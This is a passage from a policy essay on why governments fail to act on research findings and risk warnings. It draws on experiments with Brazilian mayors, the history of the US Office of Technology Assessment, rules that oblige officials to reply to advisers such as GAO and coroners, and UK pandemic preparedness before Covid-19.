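This fits the ownership explanation well, because staff were saying that no one expected an answer. It also fits the overload explanation, since a priority matters only when there is too much to do. Staff also have some reason to blame their superiors, but they could as easily have blamed weak evidence or a lack of money, and they rated both lower.

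### Mayors with the power to act

Brazilian mayors have considerable legal power over local policy, while city staff often need someone else's approval. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) tested whether telling these mayors about research changes what their governments do. Their experiment, at a 2016 convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors, covered 1,818 municipalities.

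The researchers invited 881 of the mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters reminding people to pay their taxes. A local presenter described the letters, showed a template and went through the results of several trials. In one trial in Peru, a simple reminder raised compliance by 10 per cent, and a version adding that most people pay on time raised it by 20 per cent. About 38 per cent of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities and reached someone at 81 per cent of them.

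Among municipalities that received no invitation, 32 per cent were sending reminders. Attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage points, although the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to about 20 points. Tax officials and mayors gave similar answers, which makes it less likely that mayors were merely claiming to have followed the advice.

So information can change policy when it reaches somebody who can act on it, and a lack of information is sometimes an obstacle. But assuming the mayors who attended would otherwise have behaved like the uninvited group, nearly six in ten of their municipalities were still sending no reminders up to two years later. The mayors were named and had the authority to act, but no rule required them to report what they had done with the advice. The experiment had no comparison group of officials without authority, so it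 cannot show how much the mayors' authority mattered.

Hjort and colleagues also caution that the session may have worked for some mayors only by telling them that such letters exist, and that a plain recommendation without evidence might have done as well. The letters were cheap, easy to introduce and politically harmless, and the researchers warn that better information may do less for policies that are none of these things.

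DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data to see whether existing routines mattered there too. They estimated that the session persuaded about 42 per cent of municipalities already sending a letter to adopt the recommended wording, but only 3 per cent of the others to make a change. These estimates depend on assumptions about how municipalities moved from one practice to another, and a different set of assumptions fits the data about as well. A study by the economist Michael Kremer and colleagues offers a clearer parallel. Among development projects funded by the American aid agency USAID, those that used existing distribution networks were three times as likely to reach a large scale as those that had to build new ones, although they may also have been cheaper.

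### How officials respond to evidence

If officials misread findings, it might do little good to put the findings in front of them at the right moment. Several experiments have measured how far officials' judgements move when they see new evidence. The basic model is simple:

new belief = old belief + k × (finding − old belief)

If k is the weight a person gives a finding, a person with k = 0 ignores it and a person with k = 1 accepts it completely. Under the rules of probability, k should be larger when the finding is precise and smaller when the person already has good reason to be confident.

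In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked Brazilian officials how much a programme for young children would raise test scores, then showed them the result of a real trial. Officials gave the first result an average weight of about 0.37 when revising their estimates. Some 28 per cent did not change their estimate, though rounding may explain part of this. Officials gave larger studies more weight, but not as much more as the difference in size would justify.

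Vivalt and Coville ran a similar experiment for *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), mainly at workshops held by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants changed their beliefs more in response to good news than to bad, and paid too little attention to how uncertain a result was. Together these biases could lead them to expect an effect almost 10 per cent larger than the evidence warranted and to make their range of uncertainty 31 per cent too narrow. Researchers at the workshops showed much the same biases as the officials.

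Paying too little attention to uncertainty is a particular problem with risk assessments, because the unlikely outcomes are often the ones that matter most. It is less clear that officials discount bad news. Hjort and colleagues found no such pattern in Brazil. Igei, Umetani and colleagues (2026), in *Does Evidence Affect Policy Making?*, found nearly the opposite among Japanese local officials, who were influenced most by evidence that a programme had no effect. But none of these experiments involved a warning of danger. Learning that a programme does not work may save an official money and effort, whereas acting on a warning usually takes more of both.

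Officials also have trouble judging how much an effect of a given size is worth. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked American federal employees for the highest cost at which they would support various hypothetical programmes. Their answers had an elasticity of 0.33, meaning they valued a programme with ten times the impact only about twice as highly. Some of this may reflect their preferences, such as wanting to launch something new whatever its size. But showing two programmes side by side raised the elasticity by 0.26, and adding the yearly cost per person raised it by 0.20, so part of the problem was that the programmes were hard to compare. In a survey of obstacles to using evidence, high-ranking federal employees most often chose uncertainty about how to act on it and difficulty interpreting what evidence-based recommendations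 implied.

Who delivers a finding also affects whether officials act on it. In a nationwide trial, García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues sent local policymakers advice about a low-cost policy with no ideological content. Adoption rose by 65 per cent when the institution sending the advice shared the policymaker's ideology. Vivalt, Coville and Kc, in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, found that officials would accept a programme with a 5-point smaller effect on school enrolment if a local expert recommended it. Disbelief is therefore a plausible alternative to the ownership explanation, and it can depend as much on who delivers the finding as on its content.

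Even so, officials' recommendations in an experiment can be very different from what their organisations do. Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), in *What policymakers want*, asked 1,713 American local officials to compare pairs of invented programmes and say which, if any, they would recommend to a fictional city. A large effect made a recommendation 28 percentage points more likely than no effect, while a good fit with existing processes added only 5.4 points. In the real cities that DellaVigna and colleagues studied, fit with existing processes mattered more than the size of the effect.

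The two studies are not fully comparable. Only 0.7 per cent of the officials whom Spohn and colleagues emailed took part, and the programmes in their survey were more varied than reminder letters. But the results probably differ partly because nobody in the survey had to carry out the recommendation. Officials can sincerely prefer the most effective programme and still work in a department where no one is responsible for starting it.

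### From reminder letters to risk findings

Acting on a risk finding is usually harder than changing a letter. It may mean spending a lot of money, closing a profitable site or admitting a mistake, and people who stand to lose will resist. The adoption rates from the city trials are therefore a poor guide to how often governments act on warnings. But the trials do show that findings can go unused even when most other obstacles are absent. Their findings were local, cheap to act on and politically acceptable, yet most of the new messages lapsed. Costly precautions probably face both this inertia and the resistance. However, a serious danger can get a leader's attention when a letter about parking fines would not, as Biden's response to the intelligence on Ukraine showed.

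An existing routine also only partly replaces an owner. It provides staff, a budget and a regular date on which somebody has to decide what to send. But the person who sends a yearly letter is responsible for getting it out, and may never have to explain why they didn't use the results of a trial.

The city data include two measures that come closer to ownership, and neither reliably predicts adoption. The first is whether a senior official, such as a department director, worked on the trial. Senior officials took part in 62 per cent of the trials of new messages and only 33 per cent of those that altered existing ones, so a lack of senior involvement cannot explain why so few new messages were adopted. The second is whether the department in the trial was in charge of sending the message. Adoption was an estimated 29 percentage points higher when it was, with other factors held constant,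 but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance. Such departments ran 39 of the 52 trials of new messages. Even if they accounted for all six adoptions, they would have kept only 15 per cent of the messages they tested.

Authority to act was evidently not enough. This counts against a simple version of the ownership explanation, in which a finding only needs to reach someone with the power to act on it. It is consistent with the fuller definition, under which an owner must also account for what happens, but the trials did not test that because no city required a department to report whether it had kept a successful message.

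A risk assessment is more likely to be used if the person commissioning it finds out in advance which decision it will inform and when that decision is due. If a flood assessment arrives while a city is drawing up its yearly maintenance budget, officials only need to change some of the entries, but otherwise somebody has to start a new process. The 1990 estimate on Yugoslavia had no pending decision to inform.

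Routines can also work against safety. In the trials, if a city did nothing, an existing letter stayed in use and a new one was dropped. When a warning concerns something an organisation already does, such as storing a dangerous cargo, inertia leaves the danger in place. A routine can also put weak findings into use. Cities adopted 5 of the 11 changes to existing messages that had shown no significant benefit. DellaVigna and colleagues note that some companies use software that automatically switches to whichever version performs best in a test, which removes the inertia. This automatic switch is a default action in the sense used here, and it is much safer for the wording of a web page than for an evacuation order.

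Restaurant inspections come closer to a real risk decision. In *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?*, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2019) worked with Boston's inspection department to compare three ways of choosing which restaurants to check for hygiene problems: inspectors' own judgement, a ranking by average number of past violations, and a more elaborate statistical model. The published version, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024), reports that both algorithms predicted substantially better than the inspectors, but that decisions did not improve. Inspectors often overrode the recommendations, partly to serve other aims of the department, without getting better results. The predictions fed into a decision that inspectors were already making, and inspectors had the authority to act on them or set them aside.

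## Technology assessment offices and the duty to answer advice

Legislatures are harder to advise than Boston's inspection department, where inspectors could overrule an algorithm but somebody still had to choose which restaurants to visit. A legislature has hundreds of members, and none of them has to decide anything when a report arrives. From 1974 to 1995 the United States Congress had its own agency for studying new technology, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Members of both parties praised its work, but Congress closed it. No rule had required anyone to answer its reports. By contrast, American agencies must answer the government's auditors, British ministers must answer their climate advisers, and hospitals in England and Wales must answer coroners. These duties have made it easier to see when nobody replies, but there is much less evidence that they have led anyone to act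 on the advice.

### How the office worked

Congress created OTA by statute in October 1972, chiefly because members were tired of relying on the president's experts. Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican, complained in a speech that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies" (reproduced in the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*). *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995) describes how Emilio Daddario, the Connecticut Democrat behind the idea, first imagined an early-warning body that would help the country manage the side effects of technology. Critics derided this as "technology harassment", and some members of Congress feared the office would become a rival. By 1972 the bill's supporters were promising that the office would make no policy and no recommendations. The bill also let the president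 appoint four members of the governing board, until Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, persuaded the House to fill the board with members of Congress.

The final Technology Assessment Board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party, and its chair alternated between the two chambers. The board appointed the director and could remove him. Only the chair of a congressional committee, the board, or the director after consulting the board could start a study. Keiper (2005) adds in *Science and Congress* that OTA required the consent of the committee's senior minority member, and that the board had to approve each request before work began.

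A typical study took 18 to 24 months and cost about half a million dollars. OTA had fewer than 200 staff but consulted perhaps 2,000 outside experts a year, including people with opposing interests in the subjects under study. By the time it closed, it had produced about 750 publications, counting background papers and workshop proceedings. Their subjects included nuclear power, wheelchairs, artificial insemination and missile basing.

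The statute gave these findings very little force. Congress was to use them "whenever appropriate, as one factor" in its deliberations. On the five-level scale set out earlier, OTA studies belong at the level where a named committee receives the advice but can ignore it.

OTA also gave Congress a range of options with their advantages and drawbacks, and left the choice to the politicians. One leading congressman complained to the *New York Times* that Congress needed "clear strategic advice" instead. Offering options helped OTA stay on good terms with both parties, but it made the findings harder to follow up. If OTA had recommended that a particular person do a particular thing, anyone could later have checked whether it happened. A committee that received four options and chose none had not gone against any advice. Even if Congress had imposed a duty to reply, it would have been unclear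 what the reply should address.

### Lie detectors and drug prices

In 1983 a congressional committee asked OTA to examine polygraph tests. OTA reviewed the existing research and found no scientific basis for using the tests to screen staff for security purposes. The tests detected deception better than chance in criminal investigations, but with error rates that might be significant. Five years later Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which strictly limited employers' use of the tests. Keiper writes that Congress based the Act "in no small part" on OTA's findings.

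This is one of the clearest examples of instrumental use in OTA's history, though Congress used the finding selectively. The Act restricts private employers but exempts federal, state and local government, even though OTA's firmest conclusion was about security screening, which is mostly a government practice.

The 1993 study *Pharmaceutical R&D* had no comparable effect on the law. Drug prices had worried congressional committees for more than 30 years. Critics accused companies of profiting from research that taxpayers had funded, while the companies pointed to the cost and risk of developing a drug. OTA's advisory panel included economists, activists and drug company officials. The study did not take a side, but it found that the National Institutes of Health had no mechanism to protect the public's investment in drug discovery. Researchers have cited the study widely and Keiper calls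 it a landmark, but he does not connect it with any statute.

The polygraph study was easier to act on than the drug pricing study. It dealt with a narrow practice that Congress could restrict at little public cost, and its evidence mostly supported one conclusion. Drug pricing involved a large industry and a conflict between cheaper medicines now and more research later, which further analysis could not settle. A committee had requested each study, and neither committee had to report what it did with the findings, so the comparison favours political interest over missing ownership as the explanation for why the two studies were used differently.

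Congress could also use OTA's advice more easily when it was already about to spend money. In 1994 OTA reviewed a Social Security Administration plan to spend more than $1 billion on computers. It judged the upgrade sound but found that officials had not thought enough about how they would use the equipment. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, later credited the study with saving $368 million, according to Graves and Schuman (2020), in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*. Grassley sat on OTA's board and was trying to save the office at the time, so the figure is probably generous. Still, Congress could act on the finding by changing a purchase it was already considering.

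Counting laws also misses some of OTA's influence. One former employee said its most useful effect was sometimes to persuade Congress to do nothing, which leaves no law to count. The political scientist Bruce Bimber, whom Keiper quotes, wrote that OTA "did not swing votes or change public opinion in a visible way" but helped committees frame issues. Such conceptual use is hard to demonstrate to a budget committee.

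### Why the office chose neutrality

OTA lacked a reputation for neutrality at first. In its early years, board members placed their own aides on its staff. Senator Edward Kennedy, a strong early supporter, chaired the board for its first two years and again from 1977. That year Daddario, OTA's first director, resigned abruptly. A Republican left the board soon afterwards, complaining that Kennedy had turned it into a "one-man operation". Newspapers reported that Kennedy had forced Daddario out to make room for an aide. Both men denied it, but the episode seriously damaged OTA's reputation.

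The next director, Russell Peterson, a former Republican governor of Delaware, ended the board's control over hiring. He then asked more than 5,000 outsiders what OTA should study and drew up his own list of priorities. The list included population growth and mentioned contraception, which angered Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah. Peterson left after less than a year and a half. He blamed the quarrel with Hatch, while Kunkle emphasises Congress's dislike of an office that set its own agenda. His successor, the physicist John Gibbons, learned from Peterson's experience. From 1979 Gibbons surveyed committees about what they needed and kept OTA from endorsing legislation.

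Bimber, in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, attributes this change to the structure of Congress. A president's adviser has one superior, who benefits when expert advice supports the president's policy. OTA answered to committee chairs and board members from two parties and two chambers. Taking sides would have pleased some of them and given the others a reason to cut its budget. Neutrality was therefore a survival strategy, whatever the staff believed about professional ethics.

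This account fits the sequence of events well. OTA's apparent closeness to one senator nearly destroyed it, and afterwards it became more neutral and its reputation improved. The account is also a better explanation of why OTA preferred options to recommendations than the usual one, that experts are timid. Many of OTA's staff were probably not timid, since its bluntest findings concerned one of President Ronald Reagan's favourite projects.

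Neutral procedures did not protect OTA when its conclusion clearly helped one party. In 1983 Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against nuclear missiles. In a background paper the next year, a physicist under contract to OTA judged the chance that such a defence would work as advertised "so remote that it should not serve as the basis of public expectation". The Pentagon and the White House protested, and the paper was easier to attack because OTA's usual panels had not reviewed it. Two fuller studies followed, in 1985 and 1988, and the second was so pessimistic that Democrats used it to argue for scaling the programme back.

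### The case against it, and the vote to close it

Republicans won control of both chambers in the 1994 election, after promising to cut spending and reduce committee staff by a third. Graves and Schuman list three reasons why the new leaders closed OTA: it was a useful symbolic cut, they resented its work on missile defence and other topics, and they thought its staff leaned left. Graves and Schuman consider the first reason by far the most important. OTA's budget of about $22 million was around one per cent of what Congress spent on itself. At a hearing in April 1995, David Mason of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, said that OTA did "good work and useful work", but he wanted it closed to give Republicans the moral authority for bigger cuts elsewhere. Some Democrats also favoured saving the money, including Harry Reid of Nevada, who called OTA "a luxury".

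Critics also made more substantive complaints, most often that OTA was slow. Robert Walker, the Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, said that too many reports "came well after the decisions had been made". Former staff answered that they dealt with "termites in the basement" rather than a "wolf at the door", meaning long-term problems that would come before Congress again. OTA also gave briefings and testimony while its studies were under way. The defence is reasonable for subjects such as dementia or nuclear proliferation, on which people still cited OTA's work a decade after it closed, but it doesn't help a committee that has to vote next month. OTA's directors knew this, and Roger Herdman, who took over in 1993, reorganised the agency partly because board members had told him to produce reports faster.

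Ron Packard, the California Republican in charge of the House bill, argued mainly that OTA duplicated other agencies' work. He admitted that OTA had "done a good job" but said that the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions, and the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes, could do the same work. Later events suggest that they could not do it easily. OTA in its maturity had published 20 to 30 reports a year, while the accounting office, which Congress renamed the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in 2004, produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. When the House considered moving a smaller OTA into the research service, the Senate Appropriations Committee objected that the merger would "substantially harm" that service. The Librarian of Congress, who ran the service, also opposed the move. Their objections suggest that the two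 agencies were not doing the same job.

The charge of bias is harder to assess. Kennedy's influence in the 1970s was a legitimate concern, and the first missile defence paper should have gone through normal review. But the Heritage Foundation described OTA's quality controls as about as careful as those of the other congressional agencies. It did so in the same 1984 paper that accused OTA of trying to discredit missile defence. Rush Holt, a physicist and Democratic congressman, said years later that the technology would not have worked as claimed, "so they said so". A finding is not biased just because it disappoints one party. Democrats had also controlled the House from OTA's founding until 1995, so Republicans had little reason to regard the office as theirs.

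### Whether anybody needed it

One of the 1972 bill's managers defended a separate office by arguing that technology created problems for "every committee of the Congress". This justified creating OTA but was a poor basis for protecting it. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) argues that OTA's neutrality left it with few enemies and no constituency. Kunkle, writing as Congress was deciding OTA's fate, similarly warned that an office that avoided controversy to prove it was unbiased "risks becoming invisible". Junior members could not request studies, and many newly arrived Republicans barely knew that OTA existed.

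Serving many committees cannot be the whole explanation. OTA received more requests than it could handle, so particular committees wanted particular studies. GAO also serves many committees, including 93 per cent of the full committees of Congress in the 2026 financial year, and it still exists.

Congress could also pass a law without OTA, even if a committee chair admired its studies and requested more. Bimber, quoted in Cato Unbound, observed that OTA's contribution to policymaking was "not as well formalized or institutionalized as that of its sibling agencies". A 1974 law requires one of those agencies, the Congressional Budget Office, to estimate the cost of most bills that committees approve. The budget office's staff grew from 218 in 1994 to 235 in 2015.

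A formal role gave an agency only partial protection. GAO had one and still lost about a third of its staff over the same period. House committees, which OTA mainly served, lost a third of theirs in two years. OTA's weak position helps explain why the new leaders chose to abolish it rather than another agency, but probably not why they wanted to abolish an agency at all.

Demand may have fallen further since then. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center (2026) argues that as parties have polarised, committees have collected information more for partisan fights than for designing policy. The House held about 6,000 hearings a year in the 1970s, but 2,000 in 2014. Congress never repealed OTA's statute, so it could revive the office by funding it. In 2019 the House voted to give it $6 million, but the final budget included no money for it. A revived OTA's work could again go unused unless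 some step in lawmaking depended on it.

### A Danish office that did make recommendations

Richard Sclove argued for a new kind of American office in *Reinventing Technology Assessment* (2010). He thought that OTA had made policy analysis look more objective than it can be and had failed to bring in the informed views of ordinary people. One alternative was the technology board that Denmark's parliament set up in the mid-1980s. It became known for consensus conferences, at which a small panel of citizens questions experts and then writes its own recommendations.

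In 1987 one panel considered genetic engineering in industry and agriculture, and advised against public funding for the genetic modification of animals. The Danish parliament then excluded such work from its first biotechnology research programme. The panel probably had some influence, because the decision closely matched its advice and parliament was settling the programme at about the same time. But genetic engineering was already controversial in Denmark, and politicians might have made the same decision without the panel's advice.

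The Danish board made recommendations, but the government still withdrew its funding in 2011, and it continued as an independent foundation. Danish politicians had been as free as American ones to ignore their office's advice. Offering options instead of recommendations may have limited OTA's influence, but a clearer message would not necessarily have kept it open.

### Three rules that force a reply

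Some advisers, by contrast, have a legal right to an answer. The table compares three rules that grant this right. All three specify who must respond and when, but they are weak on enforcement.

| Adviser | Who must reply | Deadline | What follows silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Accountability Office (United States) | The head of the agency that received the recommendation | 180 days | No set penalty; the recommendation stays open and Congress can ask why |
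| Climate Change Committee (United Kingdom) | Government ministers | 15 October, for a progress report due by the end of June | No set penalty; Parliament can press ministers and campaigners can go to court |
| Coroners (England and Wales) | The person or organisation that the coroner addressed | 56 days, unless the coroner allows longer | No set penalty |

An agency's reply to GAO's recommendations goes to people with power over the agency. The agency head must write to the main oversight committees in both chambers and to GAO, and must also tell the appropriations committees when the agency next asks for money. GAO then keeps a public record of the recommendations that remain open. In September 2026, for instance, it published *Director of National Intelligence*, a report on those still open at the office that oversees American intelligence agencies.

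GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* covers 2,148 recommendations made since 2011 on wasteful duplication and possible savings. By March 2026, agencies and Congress had fully carried out 72 per cent of them and partly carried out another 5 per cent. These recommendations cover only one area of GAO's work, and they range from recent ones to some that agencies have had 15 years to complete.

Parliament created the Climate Change Committee, an independent body, under the Climate Change Act 2008. Ministers must respond to its yearly progress report and explain why if they reject its advice on a carbon budget, which is a legal limit on the UK's emissions over five years. They accepted the levels it recommended for the fourth, fifth and sixth budgets, which cover 2023 to 2037.

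However, accepting a limit that takes effect a decade later is much easier than changing how people heat their homes. The High Court ruled in 2022, and again in 2024, that the government's plans for meeting its carbon budgets were unlawful. Campaign groups brought those cases, relying on the separate duty to prepare adequate plans. Because of the duty to reply, the government had answered advice regularly and in detail, but it was not on course to meet the budgets it had agreed to.

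Coroners investigate sudden and unexplained deaths. When an investigation reveals a continuing danger, the coroner must report it to someone they believe may have the power to act. This rule addresses the problem of misdirected warnings, as at Beirut. The recipient must describe what they have done or will do, with a timetable, or explain why they propose to do nothing.

Many recipients appear not to reply. France, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *Preventable Deaths Involving Medicines*, examined coroners' reports from England and Wales over about a decade and found that about half of the replies due were missing from the judiciary's website. Some organisations may have sent replies that were never posted, so the true reply rate is probably higher. But relatives, journalists and other hospitals cannot learn from unpublished replies. The duty to reply is weak if, as it appears, about half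 of recipients can neglect it without consequence.

GAO's advantage over coroners probably comes from its permanent staff, who return to the same agencies year after year, and from sending its reports to the committees that set those agencies' budgets. A coroner usually deals with a hospital over one death and cannot make the hospital keep its promises. The wording of GAO's rule probably doesn't explain the advantage, since neither rule sets a penalty.

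### Why a high implementation rate proves little

The difference between GAO's 77 per cent and the 27 per cent of tested changes that American cities kept does not show what effect the duty to reply has. Auditors and nudge units ask for different things, and GAO's figure includes partial progress. More importantly, an adviser's success rate depends on what the adviser chooses to recommend.

An adviser who wants a high rate of completed recommendations can avoid asking for anything the recipient would refuse. Auditors may do this without being cynical, since they discuss drafts with agencies, learn what is practical and drop ideas that the agencies would not adopt. They may also ask for less in the recommendations they keep. One of GAO's open recommendations is that the Department of Energy "evaluate opportunities" to reclassify certain nuclear waste, which might save tens of billions of dollars.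 The department could satisfy this recommendation by completing an honest evaluation, then go on handling the waste as before. Evaluation may well be the right first step, but it would add as much to a count of completed recommendations as the reclassification itself.

Counting recommendations also gives a trivial correction the same weight as a major reform. As of April 2026, Congress had yet to act on a proposal to make Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, pay equal rates for certain services wherever patients receive them. According to FEDmanager's *GAO*, a trade-press article, this could save $157 billion over ten years. That is nearly $16 billion a year, about a quarter of the $62.5 billion in benefits that GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report* gives for all its work in the 2026 financial year. The change would presumably cost some hospitals a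 great deal, which may be why Congress has not acted. If the unfinished quarter of recommendations contains most of the difficult ones, the overall completion rate will greatly overstate what the recommendations have achieved.

Even when an agency or Congress does what GAO recommended, GAO may not be the reason. GAO's largest savings in 2026 included $10.1 billion from Congress's decision to reduce the Department of Energy's authority to make loans. GAO had shown that the department did not expect to use all of that authority, but members who wanted to cut spending might have found the same money without GAO's help. Isolating GAO's effect would require knowing what Congress would have done without the recommendation.

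Agencies have a duty to reply to GAO's recommendations, but Congress, which also receives them, does not. FEDmanager reports that GAO has made more than 1,150 recommendations to Congress since 2000 and that nearly a quarter remained unresolved in April 2026. A little over three-quarters had therefore been settled without any duty to reply, about the same proportion as in the larger set of savings recommendations. This rough comparison shows that a rate of around 75 per cent is possible without the duty, but it does not show that the duty is useless, because the two groups overlap and GAO can close a recommendation when events have overtaken it.

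An agency can also meet every deadline with empty replies, by agreeing in principle, describing a review already under way or promising new guidance. Agencies learn what kind of reply will be accepted. If the adviser then records the matter as answered, the duty to reply may reduce the pressure to act, because an unanswered warning at least looks unresolved.

Replies still have value despite these problems, because a written refusal gives reasons that others can challenge. Advisers are sometimes wrong, and an agency that explains why their advice is wrong may be using it properly, although Paul (2026), in *Understanding Why Federal Oversight Recommendations Stay Open*, regards recommendations that nobody carries out as a lost opportunity to improve government. Punishing every refusal would encourage agencies to accept recommendations they do not intend to carry out.

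To find out whether an agency did what it promised in its reply, the adviser has to check for the change itself, such as a new hospital procedure or a computer system that staff use. This takes money, access and a deadline. If the change has not happened, the adviser needs to be able to report that to someone who can withhold the agency's budget or order it to act.

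## Pandemic planning in the United Kingdom: an owner without enough authority

Before Covid-19, Britain's health department was the official owner of pandemic risk. In 2016 officials tested the country's plans in a four-day exercise and drew 22 lessons from it. Ministers then set up a board to see that departments acted on them, but 14 of the 22 were still incomplete in June 2020, three months after the first lockdown began. Most of the evidence comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, which can compel people to produce documents and testify. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the Inquiry's first report, concludes that the government's planning failed its citizens.

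### A risk assessment with two scenarios

The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit of the Cabinet Office, compiled the national risk assessment with other departments. The Cabinet Office coordinates the work of the British government. The full assessment was secret, but from 2008 the Secretariat published a shorter National Risk Register. From 2005, officials consistently ranked pandemic influenza as the most serious civil emergency facing the country. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, his first-day briefing put the chance of a flu pandemic at 3 per cent in any year and the number of deaths in a "reasonable worst case" at 750,000.

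A reasonable worst case is a severe but plausible version of a risk, which planners use to work out what they would need. The UK had only two for infectious disease, one for a flu pandemic and one for an outbreak of a new disease modelled on the SARS coronavirus of 2002–03.

| Year of assessment | Deaths in a flu pandemic | Deaths from a new infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
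| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

By June 2023 official figures showed more than 225,000 deaths involving Covid-19 in the United Kingdom, over a thousand times the 2019 estimate for a new disease. The expert committee behind the SARS scenario thought an outbreak on the scenario's scale was likely, but it was more careful than the table suggests and said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. Hallett blames the health department for using SARS as its only model, because this gave planners the impression that a disease other than flu would not spread far enough to cause a pandemic.

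Katharine Hammond, who ran the Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that the Secretariat did not have the capacity to develop several pandemic scenarios. Hallett rejects some witnesses' description of Covid-19 as a "black swan", an event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, because two other coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had caused outbreaks in the previous two decades. But she accepts that it was reasonable to put flu first, as experts across the Western world did, and that flu is still the greatest predictable threat of this kind.

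She also criticises planners for preparing to cope with mass illness rather than prevent it, for neglecting knock-on effects and vulnerable people, and for failing to connect the assessment to practical plans. Between 2008 and 2019, for example, the risk assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. When the Inquiry asked for the plan several times, the government produced only interim plans belonging to two health agencies, and Hallett is not satisfied that a national plan ever existed. Apparently, nobody who read the assessments during those eleven years was required to check that it did.

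### The lead government department

The British government assigns each risk in the national assessment to the department that handles the subject day to day. This "lead government department" is responsible for planning, response and recovery. The arrangement should prevent the kind of confusion seen at Beirut, because anyone can look up which department is responsible for a risk. The lead department for pandemics in England was the Department of Health and Social Care.

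Hallett argues that the model cannot work for emergencies that affect the whole of government and society. If health officials had wanted disease-control facilities at the border, they would have needed the Home Office to build them, and the trade and foreign ministries might reasonably have objected. Financial support for people and businesses during a pandemic would have needed money from the Treasury. The health department could not settle a dispute over either. Oliver Letwin, a Cabinet Office minister until 2016, told the Inquiry that no single department could "own" such a risk.

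When Covid-19 arrived, the prime minister and the Cabinet Office took charge of the response instead of the department that had led the planning. A government review in 2022 found that departments were sometimes reluctant to take responsibility and that the Cabinet Office was sometimes reluctant to give it up.

### Exercise Cygnus

Exercise Cygnus, held from 18 to 21 October 2016, was a command-post exercise, in which people practise making decisions without sending anyone into the field. Participants worked through a severe flu pandemic but did not test whether they could stop or slow the virus in its early stages. Public Health England, the national public health agency, reported afterwards that the country's plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". One concern was how much help hospitals would need from social care if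 they moved patients into care facilities to free beds.

Only 8 of the 42 local resilience forums, the partnerships that plan for emergencies in each area, took part in the exercise. All of them were on the report's distribution list. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the report only in 2020, after another organisation went to court. The Royal College of Nursing and private care home providers could not learn from it either. The association did not know until 2022 about Alice, a separate 2016 exercise that dealt with a dangerous new infection other than flu. Its chief executive, Mark Lloyd, said that knowing how important quarantine might be would have changed local plans.

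Ministers discussed pandemic flu at a committee on threats and hazards in February 2017. Nobody there referred to the main conclusion of Cygnus, but the committee agreed to three useful pieces of work. The government would consider encouraging non-essential workers to stay at home, plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and look at more radical ways to control transmission.

In March 2017 the committee set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, chaired jointly by officials from the Cabinet Office and the health department. Its work plan covered hospital guidance, social care, staff absence, the handling of large numbers of deaths and a draft emergency law. The plan left out all three ideas that ministers had agreed to pursue.

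That August, Hammond told the national security adviser that the health department still had not committed enough resources to the programme. The board's original deadline was early 2018. In April 2018 the two ministers responsible wrote that "a lot has been achieved" and promised another update a year later. When Hancock took over, he found the board reassuring because it meant there was "a resourced structure to make it happen". By then the ministerial committee had already held its last meeting, in February 2017.

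The health department was a named owner on paper, but it had limited authority, too few staff on the programme and no active committee to answer to. The committee's inactivity may have mattered most, because an active committee could have noticed that its three requests were missing from the plan and asked why the deadline had slipped.

### What displaced the work

In late 2018 the government began moving staff to Operation Yellowhammer, its preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. At a meeting in November, the chair of the readiness board reminded members that prioritising one area should not mean neglecting others. The board then did not meet for a year. In January 2019 the Civil Contingencies Secretariat paused everything except no-deal planning and a few essential activities.

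The effects spread beyond London. Northern Ireland stopped work on guidance for a surge in patients and did not resume it before the pandemic. Scotland's board did not meet between November 2018 and June 2019. Wales seems to have decided to wait for the UK board to update the 2011 national flu strategy. Scotland had completed 14 of the 22 Cygnus recommendations when the pandemic struck, but the count alone is a poor measure of its readiness. The unfinished recommendations included expanding social care and checking that protective equipment fitted the staff who would wear it, which would probably have saved more lives than some of the completed ones.

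Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, argued that Yellowhammer had made the country "match fit" for Covid-19. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy, learned more about supply chains and built up stocks of critical medicines. These were real benefits, but they did not give care homes more capacity. The flu programme was already late when Yellowhammer took its staff, and Hallett concludes that it would have missed its deadline anyway.

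Overload is a stronger explanation here than it was for the American response to Yugoslavia, because the documents show which work stopped, when, and what replaced it. Such disruption was common, as at least 32 emergencies had forced the Cabinet Office to change its priorities since 2009. At least one minister knew about the pause, since Dowden's 2019 briefings mentioned "re-prioritisation". Stopping the flu work may have been defensible, given how close a no-deal exit seemed. But ministers had no regular meeting at which somebody had to set out what the pause would leave undone and ask them to accept that risk.

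### The Inquiry's remedies and the government's reply

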